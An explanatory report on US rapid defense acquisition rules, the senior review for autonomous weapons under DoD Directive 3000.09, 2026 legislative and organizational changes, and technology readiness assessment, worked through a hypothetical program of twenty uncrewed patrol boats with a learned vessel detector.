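# Milestone reviews in rapid defense acquisition: judging whether AI autonomy is ready

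## How rapid acquisition reaches its decisions

Rapid acquisition is a set of procedures that lets a military buy and field new equipment within a few years, while a conventional weapons program can take well over a decade. Much of the time saved comes from fewer formal reviews and less paperwork. The United States has run such programs on a large scale since Congress authorized a "middle tier" of acquisition in the fiscal year 2016 defense law. The rules are mostly public and appear in Title 10 of the U.S. Code and in the numbered instructions of the Department of Defense, which recent documents call the Department of War.

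The acquisition system relies on milestone reviews, at which a program must show evidence before it gets money or permission for the next stage. Engineers can predict much of an engine's or a radio's behavior from its design. Software that has learned its task from examples is harder to judge because it may do well in one harbor and badly in the next. A fast program gives officials fewer scheduled opportunities to discover such differences.

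### The program manager and the decision authority

The program manager is responsible for a program's cost, schedule and performance, and prepares the case for each review. The decision authority, called the "milestone decision authority" in conventional programs, is the official who decides at the review whether the program may proceed. Under the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), usually cited as Instruction 5000.02, the manager plans the program, readies it for key decisions and carries out the approved strategy. The decision authority specifies the decision points and fits their timing and scope to the system's complexity, risk and urgency.

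The two officials decide which regulatory documents the program will produce through a method called "tailoring in". The manager proposes the documents and their form. The decision authority reviews the proposal and records the outcome in an acquisition decision memorandum, a signed order that starts or redirects a program. Neither official can set aside a statutory requirement unless the statute allows it, and tailoring does not cover the senior review that some autonomous weapons need. But it does cover much of the information a reviewer would want about a learned component, so the reviewer will see that information only if someone asks for it early.

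### Milestones A, B and C

A conventional program, which the department calls a "major capability acquisition", moves through fixed phases. In the opening phase, according to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, analysts settle on a workable concept, turn gaps in military capability into system requirements, and plan the acquisition strategy. The phase ends at Milestone A, where approval lets the program pay for prototypes and for work on immature technologies.

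The Defense Acquisition University's guide *Technology Maturity and Risk Reduction (TMRR) Phase* describes what happens next. Normally several competing firms demonstrate new technologies in a relevant environment. Engineers hold a preliminary design review unless the decision authority waives it. The largest programs also need an independent cost estimate and an independent assessment of technical risk. This work lowers the risk until an official can sign a development contract with some confidence.

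At Milestone B, the decision authority decides whether to commit to a formal program and begin engineering and manufacturing development, which turns a prototype into a design that a factory can build. This is the standard point for judging whether the technology is mature enough to support a program, and the largest programs must present a formal assessment of technology readiness. At Milestone C, after development, the authority decides whether to begin production and deployment, usually with a small first batch.

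Two kinds of testing support these decisions. Developmental testing informs the design and measures technical progress. According to DAU, testers use it to compare prototypes, judge critical technologies and collect data for checking simulations. Operational testing has typical users work with the system under realistic conditions. An operational test agency can contribute before Milestone B through an early operational assessment, but that is typically an analysis of plans, models and early developmental data, not a full trial. A program can have excellent developmental evidence that a detector finds ships in recorded video but no operational evidence on whether a tired watch officer notices when it misses one.

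### Autonomy, AI and twenty patrol boats

Autonomy is the delegation of a task to a machine that performs it without continuous human control. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one way to achieve it, but either can exist without the other. An autopilot that holds a compass course by fixed rules steers autonomously but has no learned components. A neural network that marks ships on a screen for a human helmsman is AI, but the helmsman still steers. A review needs to distinguish the two because they raise different concerns. Reviewers depend heavily on tests to judge a learned component because they cannot simply read its rules. For autonomy, they have to ask what happens when the machine is wrong and no person checks its output before it takes effect.

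In a hypothetical program, a navy wants 20 uncrewed patrol boats that must keep at least 100 meters from other vessels. At its top speed of 10 meters per second, about 19 knots, a boat can cross that margin in ten seconds. A learned detector finds other vessels, and a route planner uses its output to choose the course and speed. A much simpler stop monitor, separate from both, halts the boat when it is about to break the 100-meter limit. The detector is the AI component of the boat's autonomy, which includes every step from camera to propeller.

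### The faster routes

Section 3602 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* governs the middle tier, which offers two paths, rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities* covers commanders' immediate needs, and its *Software acquisition pathways* covers programs that are mainly software. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Middle Tier of Acquisition* (2019), known as Instruction 5000.80, sets the working rules for the middle-tier law. The department amended the instruction in November 2024.

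| Route | Time limit | Entry condition | Main documents | Decision points in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid prototyping | Usable prototype in the field within 5 years | Innovative technology, mature enough to prototype in that time | Decision memorandum; major systems add an approved requirement, acquisition strategy and cost estimate | Entry; outcome at the end |
| Rapid fielding | Production begins within 6 months; fielding ends within 5 years | Proven technology, minimal development | As for prototyping; major systems add a sustainment plan | Entry; initial production; outcome at the end |
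| Urgent capability acquisition | 2 to 24 months | Urgent need; normally proven technology and fixed-price contracts | Statement of the need; acquisition and funding strategy | Deployment; later, whether to end, sustain or transfer the capability |
| Software pathway | Aim: show operational value within 1 year of first funding, then update at least yearly | Proven technologies; hardware only if commercial or already developed | The department tailors them | The department tailors them |

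The middle-tier limits are firmer than the entry conditions. A program may not plan to exceed five years, and it needs a waiver to overrun, which the service's own acquisition executive can grant for all but the largest programs. The Department of Defense counts the five years from the day the decision authority signs the entry memorandum, but Congress counts from the approval of the requirement, which may come earlier. The department also discourages using the middle tier for major systems that focus mainly on technology development.

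The standard for completing rapid prototyping is low. The prototype must work in an operational environment and leave behind a "residual operational capability", which the instruction defines as any military utility that an operational user can put in the field. A patrol boat that keeps its distance only in daylight and in a quiet bay could qualify. A major system entering rapid prototyping must file a test strategy or an assessment of test results. For rapid fielding it must file both, and an assessment of an operational demonstration must support the decision to start production. Because the boats have a new detector, they belong in prototyping first. They could then move into a follow-on fielding program. DAU's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* includes this sequence in its outline of the pathway.

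Urgent acquisition cuts the most process. The department aims to plan in weeks and to develop and produce in months, with cost ceilings in Instruction 5000.02 of $525 million for research, development and testing or $3.065 billion for procurement, in fiscal 2020 dollars. Congress still requires an operational assessment, and the official who decides on deployment must be told of any shortfall against the original requirement. But under the U.S. Code, the department may not adopt a process that makes such a shortfall the determining factor. If an assessor saw one of the boats pass within 60 meters of a ferry, no department rule could make that finding alone stop the deployment, though the responsible official could still refuse to deploy. When a system deploys before operational testing is complete, the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation keeps a right of access to its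 operational records to finish that testing.

The software pathway fits the detector and planner better than the hull. Under the U.S. Code, the pathway can cover hardware only if the acquired software is embedded in it and the hardware is a commercial product or an item that needs no development. Congress left the Department of Defense to tailor the "key decision-making and oversight events" and the role of testing. A manager may also combine pathways, buying the boats through the middle tier and the autonomy through the software pathway. The department then expects the manager to define the transition points and prepare in advance the information each new pathway requires.

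### A program with no Milestone B

Instruction 5000.80 contains no Milestone A, B or C. A rapid prototyping program has a decision at the start and another at the end, when the decision authority signs a memorandum stating whether the prototype has moved to another program, stays in use in the field or goes no further. The instruction does not require a maturity review in the years between.

For programs below the cost threshold for a major system, the signed memorandum is the only entry document that the service must place in the department's central files. A fleet of 20 small boats could well fall below that threshold. The instruction still requires each service to run processes that produce an acquisition strategy and a test strategy, but how thorough these are depends on the people who write them. The acquisition executive, who is the decision authority by default, may delegate that role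 as far down as the program manager, so the person who prepares the case may also judge it.

The manager has to write the reviews into the acquisition strategy. The Department of Defense assigns this task when it tells managers to "tailor in" reviews, assessments and documents to suit a program's risks. A useful entry names the decision, the official who makes it, the evidence due beforehand and the money or permission that depends on it. For the boats, sensible review points would be the first run without a safety crew, the first patrol outside a controlled range and the order for the bulk of the fleet. The decision authority should then confirm these points in the entry memorandum, because a review that exists only in the manager's calendar is easy to drop when the schedule slips. If the manager holds delegated decision authority, the strategy should also bring in a reviewer from outside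 the program office.

Some programs will still get outside scrutiny. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can place a middle-tier program under oversight and must then approve its tailored test strategy. The under secretary for research and engineering can do something similar for developmental testing. The largest programs need written approval from the under secretary for acquisition before they may use the middle tier. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) recounts that the acquisition under secretary's office set up monthly governance meetings in October 2018 while noting that middle-tier programs did not need its approval, and that the deputy secretary imposed the written-approval rule for the largest ones only in December 2019. By then, the services' testers had asserted their own role. The Air Force wrote "Rapid does not mean reckless" in a test policy of January 2019.

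Within two years of its start, every middle-tier program must send the under secretary's office a transition plan. The plan gives a timeline for finishing all the documents that the next pathway will require, which must be done at least three months before the program ends. Nobody has to certify that the autonomy works when the plan is filed, but the manager has to find out what the next pathway requires. If the boats are heading for rapid fielding, they will need proof that the technology is mature and results from an operational demonstration. If they are heading for a conventional program, they may have to pass Milestone B or C, which involves testers and independent assessors. This evidence takes years to collect, so the two-year mark is a good time for the manager to schedule a formal review of the detector and the stop monitor.

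In December 2024, Congress added a provision to the U.S. Code that lets the service acquisition executive permit further rounds of prototyping and fielding within the same program once it has fielded an operational capability. Each round lasts about five years, and the number of rounds is unlimited. Defense Acquisition Magazine interprets the provision as covering only rapid prototyping and notes that it awaits implementing policy. Instruction 5000.80 predates the provision by a month. A boat program could in principle field a modest first version, improve it for fifteen years and never face a Milestone B, so the reviews its manager defined at the outset matter more.

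### Who decides in late 2026

The offices above the program manager changed repeatedly in 2026, and some changes remain unfinished in early December. The framework, Instruction 5000.02, changed first, and DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates its Change 2 to April 8, 2026. In early September, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, included Change 2 along with Instruction 5000.80, still in its 2024 form, and the separate instructions on urgent acquisition, major capability acquisition, software and testing. The pathways therefore remained in place. The manager and decision authority roles described earlier are based on the June 2022 text, and anyone drafting a strategy now should check them against Change 2.

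The military has also replaced its process for approving requirements. According to AFACPO, an Air Force acquisition site, the Joint Force Requirements Process took over from the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System on January 15, 2026. Under the old system, the Joint Staff vetted what the services wanted to buy. Middle-tier programs were exempt from that system, and the exemption probably carries over. Instruction 5000.80 frees them from the guidance in the Joint Chiefs' Instruction 5123.01, and the latest edition of that instruction contains the new process. However, the statute, as printed in August 2025, exempts them by name only from the old system's manual. Either way, managers must send their approved documents to the Joint Staff within 14 days.

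A portfolio acquisition executive, who replaces the program executive officer, now ranks between the manager and the acquisition executive. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 promised these executives the authority to direct program outcomes, move money and adjust system features. According to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), the Air Force gave all its program executive officers the new title on July 4, 2026, in a memorandum that also delegates milestone decision authority.

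Uncrewed systems have a separate reporting chain. On July 1, 2026, the department created a Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, who answers to the deputy secretary. The official release, published in Seapower Magazine as *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), gives the office "direct oversight and direction" of all unmanned activities and their funding lines, including those of the services. *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) described the step as a transfer of power away from the services. But the release does not mention milestone decisions, and Instruction 5000.80 still makes the service's acquisition executive the default decision authority. *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (Vincent, 2026), citing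 unnamed sources, reported that by October Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, was steering the office and Bonnie Evangelista was leading its procurement.

Seapower Magazine's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) reports that on August 6 the acting Navy secretary set up a Navy counterpart to the department-wide office, to work with it on robotic and autonomous systems. Its acting head, Christopher Miller, is also acting portfolio acquisition executive for the same systems. The manager of the 20 patrol boats would most likely report to him, and the department-wide office would have a say in the funding.

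Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, but it does not exist yet. It would be a four-star command with "service-like authorities" that combines buying drones with using them in combat. A new combatant command needs legislation, and Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that an interim team called Project Agincourt would prepare for the command. The team's memorandum of November 30 sets October 1, 2027 as the date for initial operating capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team is to confer with Congress on acquisition authorities by December 31, and the department is to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027. If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the authorities already available, according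 to the memorandum.

A prototyping program that starts now will probably still be running when the command opens, and its decision authority could change partway through. The boats' manager can prepare by making sure the entry memorandum identifies the decision authority by office, specifies who takes over if that office loses the role, and keeps the agreed reviews in force under the successor.

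## Whether the additional review for autonomous weapons applies

A program manager can tailor most reviews in a rapid program, but not the senior review required for certain autonomous weapons. Top defense officials must approve these weapons before development and again before fielding, whichever pathway the program uses. The patrol boat manager should determine early whether the boats need these approvals, because the design and test plan will have to satisfy the officials who grant them.

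The rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. They classify a weapon mainly by what its operator does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the classification does not depend on technical sophistication. A gun that fires at any warm object can therefore be an autonomous weapon, while a missile with an advanced neural network may not be one.

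### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which can start an engagement without anyone's approval but let an operator stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The system may still find, track, identify and rank possible targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and guide the munition in. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews fire them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets.

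Whether the review applies depends heavily on what counts as a specific group of targets. Under the directive, a particular flotilla qualifies but a type of vessel does not. An operator who orders a patrol boat to attack four craft marked on a screen has selected the targets. A patrol boat ordered to attack any missile boat found in a ten-mile square selects the targets itself, so it is an autonomous weapon.

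### The decision steps

The manager can work through the directive in four steps.

1. Check whether the system is in scope. The Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unexploded ordnance and anything else that is not a weapon system.
2. Check whether any mode of operation lets the weapon select and engage targets by itself. If none does, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If even one does, the weapon counts as autonomous.
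3. Check whether the intended use of an autonomous weapon is exempt. An operator-supervised weapon may defend an installation with people in it, or a crewed platform, against a sudden or saturating attack. It may also defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. In both cases the targets must be materiel, which ordinarily means equipment and not people. A further exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming, and does not depend on supervision.
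4. Check whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon.

Applied to the boats, the steps give these results:

| Version of the boat | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | Outside the directive | No |
| Armed; an operator selects every target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed; an operator selects targets, but the boat selects its own if the radio link fails | Autonomous | Yes |
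| Armed; the boat selects materiel targets, only to defend itself or other deployed uncrewed vessels, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous, exempt use | No |
| Armed; the boat selects and attacks vessels on patrol | Autonomous | Yes |

Neither the senior review nor the directive's requirements for verification and testing apply to the unarmed boat. The directive governs the use of force, and the 100-meter limit concerns navigation. An unarmed boat can still kill people if it rams a ferry at 10 meters per second, so the program's own reviews have to cover that risk.

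When an operator selects every target, the boat still needs rigorous verification and validation, developmental and operational testing, a legal review and trained operators. The manager should also keep a written record of why the boat needs no senior review. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that acquisition guidance for every pathway requires this record before formal development and again before fielding.

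A contractor can change how the boat is classified by adding one feature. Suppose the software team adds a mode that keeps the gun working when the radio link drops, so that the boat can fight through jamming. The boat can now choose its own targets when no operator can stop it, so the exemptions for supervised defense do not apply. A manager who wants to avoid the senior review should make "cease fire on loss of link" a contract requirement and test it.

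The self-defense exemption also depends on whether the target is materiel. An incoming drone clearly is, but a speedboat with three people aboard is a harder case, and the directive leaves the definition to the department's dictionary. The manager should get a written answer on whether such targets qualify before relying on the exemption. The boats could also use the exemption for crewed platforms if their guns form part of a networked defense of a crewed ship. They could not use it to defend themselves, because they have nobody aboard.

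An exemption or approval covers only the use that officials considered. Combatant commanders may not use an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover without the senior approvals. An approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Smaller changes can still require new tests.

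### Who approves, and what they must find

Three officials must agree before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before formal development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The military service submits the request to the under secretary for policy.

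| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that displays, doctrine and training make this possible in practice |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon finishes within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate finding |
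| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate finding |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, to a standard that fits the harm an error could do | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
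| Operators | No separate finding | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The first approval rests on designs and plans, and the second mostly on demonstrations. The fielding list does not repeat the findings on engagement limits and non-targets, but the directive elsewhere requires testing to give confidence that a weapon stays within its limits. The manager should therefore bring test results on both to the second review. If the armed boats may fire only inside a marked area, the approvers should see what happened in trials when a target crossed the area's boundary.

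The Autonomous Weapon System Working Group supports the approving officials. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational testing and the Joint Staff. A service can ask the group whether a weapon needs the review and what problems it is likely to face there. The group only advises, but its members work for the officials who decide, so a manager who is unsure whether the review applies should have the service consult the group before the design is fixed.

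The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Only the three under secretaries and the vice chairman may request a waiver, so a program manager or a fleet commander must first persuade one of them. The waiver removes the two approvals and the findings that go with them. The services must still test the weapon and have lawyers review it.

### "Formal development" in a rapid prototype

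The directive ties the first approval to the start of formal development, which it defines by the stages of conventional programs. For the largest programs, formal development begins at Milestone B. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation phase. Rapid prototyping has neither Milestone B nor that phase, so the definition does not fit the boats.

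A manager could argue that formal development begins only if the boats later move into a conventional program. Armed prototypes might then go through up to five years of design and trials before any senior official judged whether an operator could control them. They would still need the second approval before fielding. Fielding means any operational use, as distinct from tests, exercises and experiments, and the definition expressly includes middle-tier programs and prototyping efforts. A boat that stays with a unit as a "residual operational capability" would therefore need that approval before going on a real patrol.

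Treating the boats' own preliminary design review, or whatever event fixes the armed design, as the start of formal development is safer. This fits the first approval's purpose of judging a design while engineers can still change it cheaply. It also fits the rule that a weapon the department will both develop and field needs both approvals. The manager can put the date in the acquisition strategy, ask the working group to confirm it, and have the decision authority record it in the entry memorandum.

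### The public record

The Congressional Research Service's primer, updated March 26, 2026, describes the senior review but does not give the number of reviews, approvals or waivers. It reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. It also stresses that U.S. policy does not prohibit such weapons, contrary to some news reports.

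The fiscal 2024 defense act requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The fiscal 2025 act also requires the secretary to send them a yearly report, through the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports go to the committees, so a manager looking for precedents would do better to ask the working group.

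### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* is already law. It gives the secretary 30 days after issuing a waiver to notify the defense committees in writing, so a boat could be in combat for four weeks before they heard about the waiver. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The section gives the committees no power to stop a waiver. Congress also added legal reviews to the subjects of the yearly report.

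Five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026, according to Just Security. Two of them, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on June 8. The bill would write a review into Title 10 and require the first verification before a decision to enter "prototyping or formal development". That wording would remove the uncertainty about when the boats must be reviewed, since an armed boat would need verification before the rapid prototyping program began.

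The bill would also have the under secretary for research and engineering verify the weapon both times, consulting the vice chairman before fielding, and the under secretary for policy would lose the power to refuse. Each verification would last three years, although a substantially similar variant of a verified system would also count as verified. A boat program that ran for fifteen years under the new rules on repeated prototyping would have to renew its verification several times.

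Coons and Reed's bill would sort weapons into two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails to act as designed, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. AI capabilities would have their own two levels, with Level 2 covering those that use legally protected personal data or whose failure would severely affect the mission. The levels measure risk and do not specify how much judgment a person must exercise, although the bill calls them "levels of human judgment". The review is the same at both levels, except that Level 2 AI also needs a privacy assessment.

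The bill covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so the boats' detector would probably need verification even if an operator selected every target. It is less clear whether a detector on an unarmed boat would need it. The bill's ten exceptions include "unarmed platforms", but the exceptions are listed as categories of autonomous weapon systems, so they may not exempt a detector that counts as an AI capability.

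Most of the exceptions repeat the directive's exclusions and exempt uses. One is wider than the directive's version because it would let a supervised weapon intercept sudden or saturating attacks by materiel targets even where there were no people to protect. A new exception would cover a weapon that no human continuously monitors. The secretary would have to review the weapon, find it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives under continuous supervision, and then notify the defense committees. Any one of those committees could block the exception by objecting within 30 days.

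The bill has no general waiver for urgent need. It would let the under secretary temporarily waive only the updated legal review, in a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The text permits the waiver "for longer than one year", which reads like a drafting error where a one-year limit was intended.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which it finished marking up on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review into law and add test criteria. Operators would need a way to supervise and stop the weapons, and the weapons would need a fail-safe return to manual control and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The department would also keep a repository of failures, unintended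 behavior and near misses. The draft gives much of the work to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would instead direct the department to establish or revise guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force, including target lists and strike plans. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supported oversight but doubted that officials would loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved. The directive does not currently cover a patrol boat that sends possible targets to a missile battery, because the boat is unarmed, but such guidelines could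 cover its software.

A Senate vote to take up the Armed Services Committee's bill failed 50 to 46 on July 14, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its own bill on July 22. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. This compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is still a bill.

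Section 226 of the compromise concerns "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels", so the boats' manager should read it first. No section heading in the compromise's procurement and research titles mentions a review of autonomous weapons. The same titles in the committee's original, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), had no such heading either, so its absence does not show that negotiators dropped the review. The provisions could appear later, among the acquisition rules or in the general provisions, where Congress put the 2026 waiver notice.

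Before relying on the directive alone, the manager should check those later titles for a review that comes before prototyping, a verification that expires, and rules for AI that only supports targeting. Until a new act takes effect, the directive and the 2026 notice requirement still apply.

### Are the terms clear enough?

Much of the disagreement concerns the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association objects that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. An August 2018 U.S. government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defended the vagueness on the grounds that the right level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. The time available to act can range from seconds for a gun that must stop an incoming missile to perhaps an hour for a boat shadowing a suspicious trawler.

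On this view, a commander who decides where, when and why to use a weapon has already exercised human judgment over it, even without controlling it manually. The government also argued in March 2018 that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians, so a fixed minimum of human control could sometimes do harm. The directive also contains more concrete requirements. Operators must be able to see the system's status and switch its functions on and off, and a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits must stop or request operator input.

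But none of these requirements includes a number, so two groups of approvers could reasonably disagree about the same boat. The directive makes "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" a research priority for the under secretary for research and engineering. The directive doesn't define "urgent military need" or set a time limit for waivers. Only a few senior officials can grant waivers, which makes casual use unlikely, but those officials are also under the most pressure to field weapons during a war.

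The government's argument works for a policy that has to cover every weapon, but it is a much weaker guide for engineers who need to know what to build for one program. The Senate committee's list would help, because a tester can check whether a boat recorded why it chose a target. Without waiting for Congress, the manager could write into the armed boats' requirements that an operator confirms each target, that a stop command takes effect within two seconds, and that the gun locks if the link is silent for one second. The approvers may want stricter figures, and the manager should find that out at the first review, while the design can still change.

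## Rating the maturity of an autonomy component

At each review, the decision authority needs to know how mature the boats' technology is. The Department of Defense rates maturity by technology readiness level (TRL), from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real missions. NASA developed the scale in the 1970s. In 1999 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that immature technology put weapon programs at greater risk and recommended wider use of the levels. The department endorsed them two years later.

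The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), issued by the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, contains this history and the current instructions. The guidebook is advisory and suits hardware and conventional software well. A learned component needs more care because a rating that was accurate at the trial can be wrong a week later if engineers have retrained the network or the weather has changed.

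### The nine levels

The department has separate hardware and software definitions for each level. The patrol boats' detector runs on a processor inside the hull, but it counts as software because the program is developing and rating its code. The table paraphrases the software definitions and applies them to the detector.

| Level | What engineers must have shown | What it could mean for the detector |
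|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, in research | Papers show that neural networks can find ships in images |
| 2 | A possible application, studied on paper or with synthetic data | A study proposes finding vessels with a small boat's cameras |
| 3 | Critical functions work in the laboratory, on partly representative data | A trial network finds vessels in a few harbor videos |
| 4 | Basic components work together in the laboratory | The network handles a fully representative set of recordings on a desktop computer |
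| 5 | The module works in a relevant environment, with simulated links to other systems | It runs on the boat's type of processor, using recordings made at sea, and feeds a simulated planner |
| 6 | The module works end to end in a relevant environment, on full-scale realistic problems | It finds vessels from a prototype boat on a controlled range and reports them over the boat's real data links |
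| 7 | A system prototype works in an operational environment | The prototype does the same on a patrol route among ordinary traffic |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests, with the most serious defects resolved | The version meant for the fleet passes |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds in real missions | The fleet has patrolled with it |

The levels rank achievements but do not measure the effort between them. Moving from level 3 to level 4 may take far less work than moving from 6 to 7, so a manager cannot assume that a detector at level 6 is two-thirds finished. From level 5 upward, a software rating requires a detailed architecture showing everything that affects the software's operation, which for the detector includes the cameras, the processor and the link to the planner.

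### Level 6 and the "relevant environment"

Level 6 is the usual requirement for entering full development. Under the law in force when the guidebook was published in June 2023, a major program could not pass Milestone B until the decision authority certified that its technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment". The statutory passage quoted in the guidebook does not specify a level, but OUSD(R&E) treats level 6 as required for approval. If the technology falls short, the decision authority can consider the manager's plans for reducing the risk and waive the certification.

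A failure discovered after level 6 can delay the program and raise its cost. Engineers test a component in simulated surroundings at level 5 and a representative prototype at level 6, so fewer basic surprises should remain when the contractor starts designing for production. By Milestone C, critical technologies should be able to reach level 7.

A rapid prototype has no Milestone B. For a prototype with new technology, OUSD(R&E) suggests a tailored assessment, done during planning, of whether the technology is mature enough to be developed and fielded within five years. A detector at level 4 could pass if the plan for improving it were convincing. The manager can still require level 6 later, for example before the boats' first patrol outside a controlled range.

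Programs in rapid fielding may not need a full assessment, but they should check whether the operating environment is new. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle built for the desert that the military wants to send to the jungle. Boats proven in a sheltered gulf would need the same check before moving to the open ocean.

A relevant environment is a test setting that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real operations. The conditions must represent the full range of intended uses, so a few demonstrations under favorable conditions do not qualify. For software, the conditions also include crowded networks and cyberattacks.

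Engineers can meet this standard by testing the technology across the whole range of uses, or by testing the important uses and extending the results by accepted methods of analysis. The second approach works well for a hull because naval architects have long combined calculations with scale-model tests in a towing tank. It works badly for a learned detector because no comparably accepted method predicts from calm-water results how a neural network will respond to spray on the lens. Most of the evidence for the detector therefore has to come from testing it in the conditions it will meet.

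The guidebook's advice on missile sensors applies well to the boats' cameras. A test from a tower may be enough for level 5 if motion does not affect the sensor; otherwise, an aircraft or missile may have to carry it. A camera on a pier records the same ferries as one on a patrol boat, but its horizon never tilts and no wave hides a low vessel from it. Pier tests could therefore support a rating for calm water but not for rough seas.

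### The five steps of an assessment

The department took its procedure from GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), which drew on meetings and interviews with more than 180 experts.

The work starts with assembling a team and writing a plan that states who will use the results, which definitions apply, how much evidence is enough and how the team will handle disagreement. The team usually has three to five experts, who need recent experience in the technologies and should be independent of the program. The boats' team should include someone who has tested neural networks and someone who has tested small craft at sea. The program manager usually assembles and guides the team, and so has some influence over who gives the rating. If fully independent experts are unavailable, a separate review board can check the team's methods and conclusions. The board would be especially useful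 where the manager also holds delegated decision authority.

The team then identifies the critical technology elements, the new or newly applied technologies the system depends on. The manager drafts the list, and the team adds or removes items. GAO supplies two groups of questions for this. The technical questions include whether the technology is new, modified, meant for a different environment or likely to interact badly with other systems. The programmatic questions cover whether a poor understanding of the technology could seriously affect cost, schedule or performance. A technology belongs on the list if the answer to at least one question in each group is "yes".

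The detector and the planner are clearly critical elements, since the guidebook's own examples include sense-and-avoid algorithms for an uncrewed aircraft and a neural network that identifies unexploded ordnance. The hull is less obvious. Suppose it is a commercial design that has sailed for years with crews aboard. The patrol boats will have nobody aboard to clear a blocked cooling intake, so this is a new use of a familiar technology and the manager should list the hull too. Listing everything would take money and attention from the risky parts, but too short a list can miss problems in how parts fit together.

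In the third step, the team rates each element against evidence it agreed on with the manager beforehand. It can assign a level, ask for more information, or decline to rate the element because the test article or test setting differed too much from the real system or setting. The team rarely declines, but it would be justified in doing so for a detector tested only on simulated waves.

The fourth step is to write a report that explains each rating and cites the supporting evidence by page. The manager and technical staff check the facts, and the responsible official responds in writing, noting any disagreement. In the largest programs, the service's acquisition executive sends the report to the under secretary for research and engineering, who gives the decision authority an independent opinion.

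Finally, if the findings show that an element is immature, the program manager can switch to a backup technology, ask for a less demanding requirement or revise the estimates of cost and risk. The manager can also write a technology maturation plan, which sets out the tests, money and time needed to reach the next level. The plan should include "off-ramps", points at which the program will abandon the technology if results are too poor. OUSD(R&E) calls it unacceptable to assume that an element found to be immature will mature without intervention.

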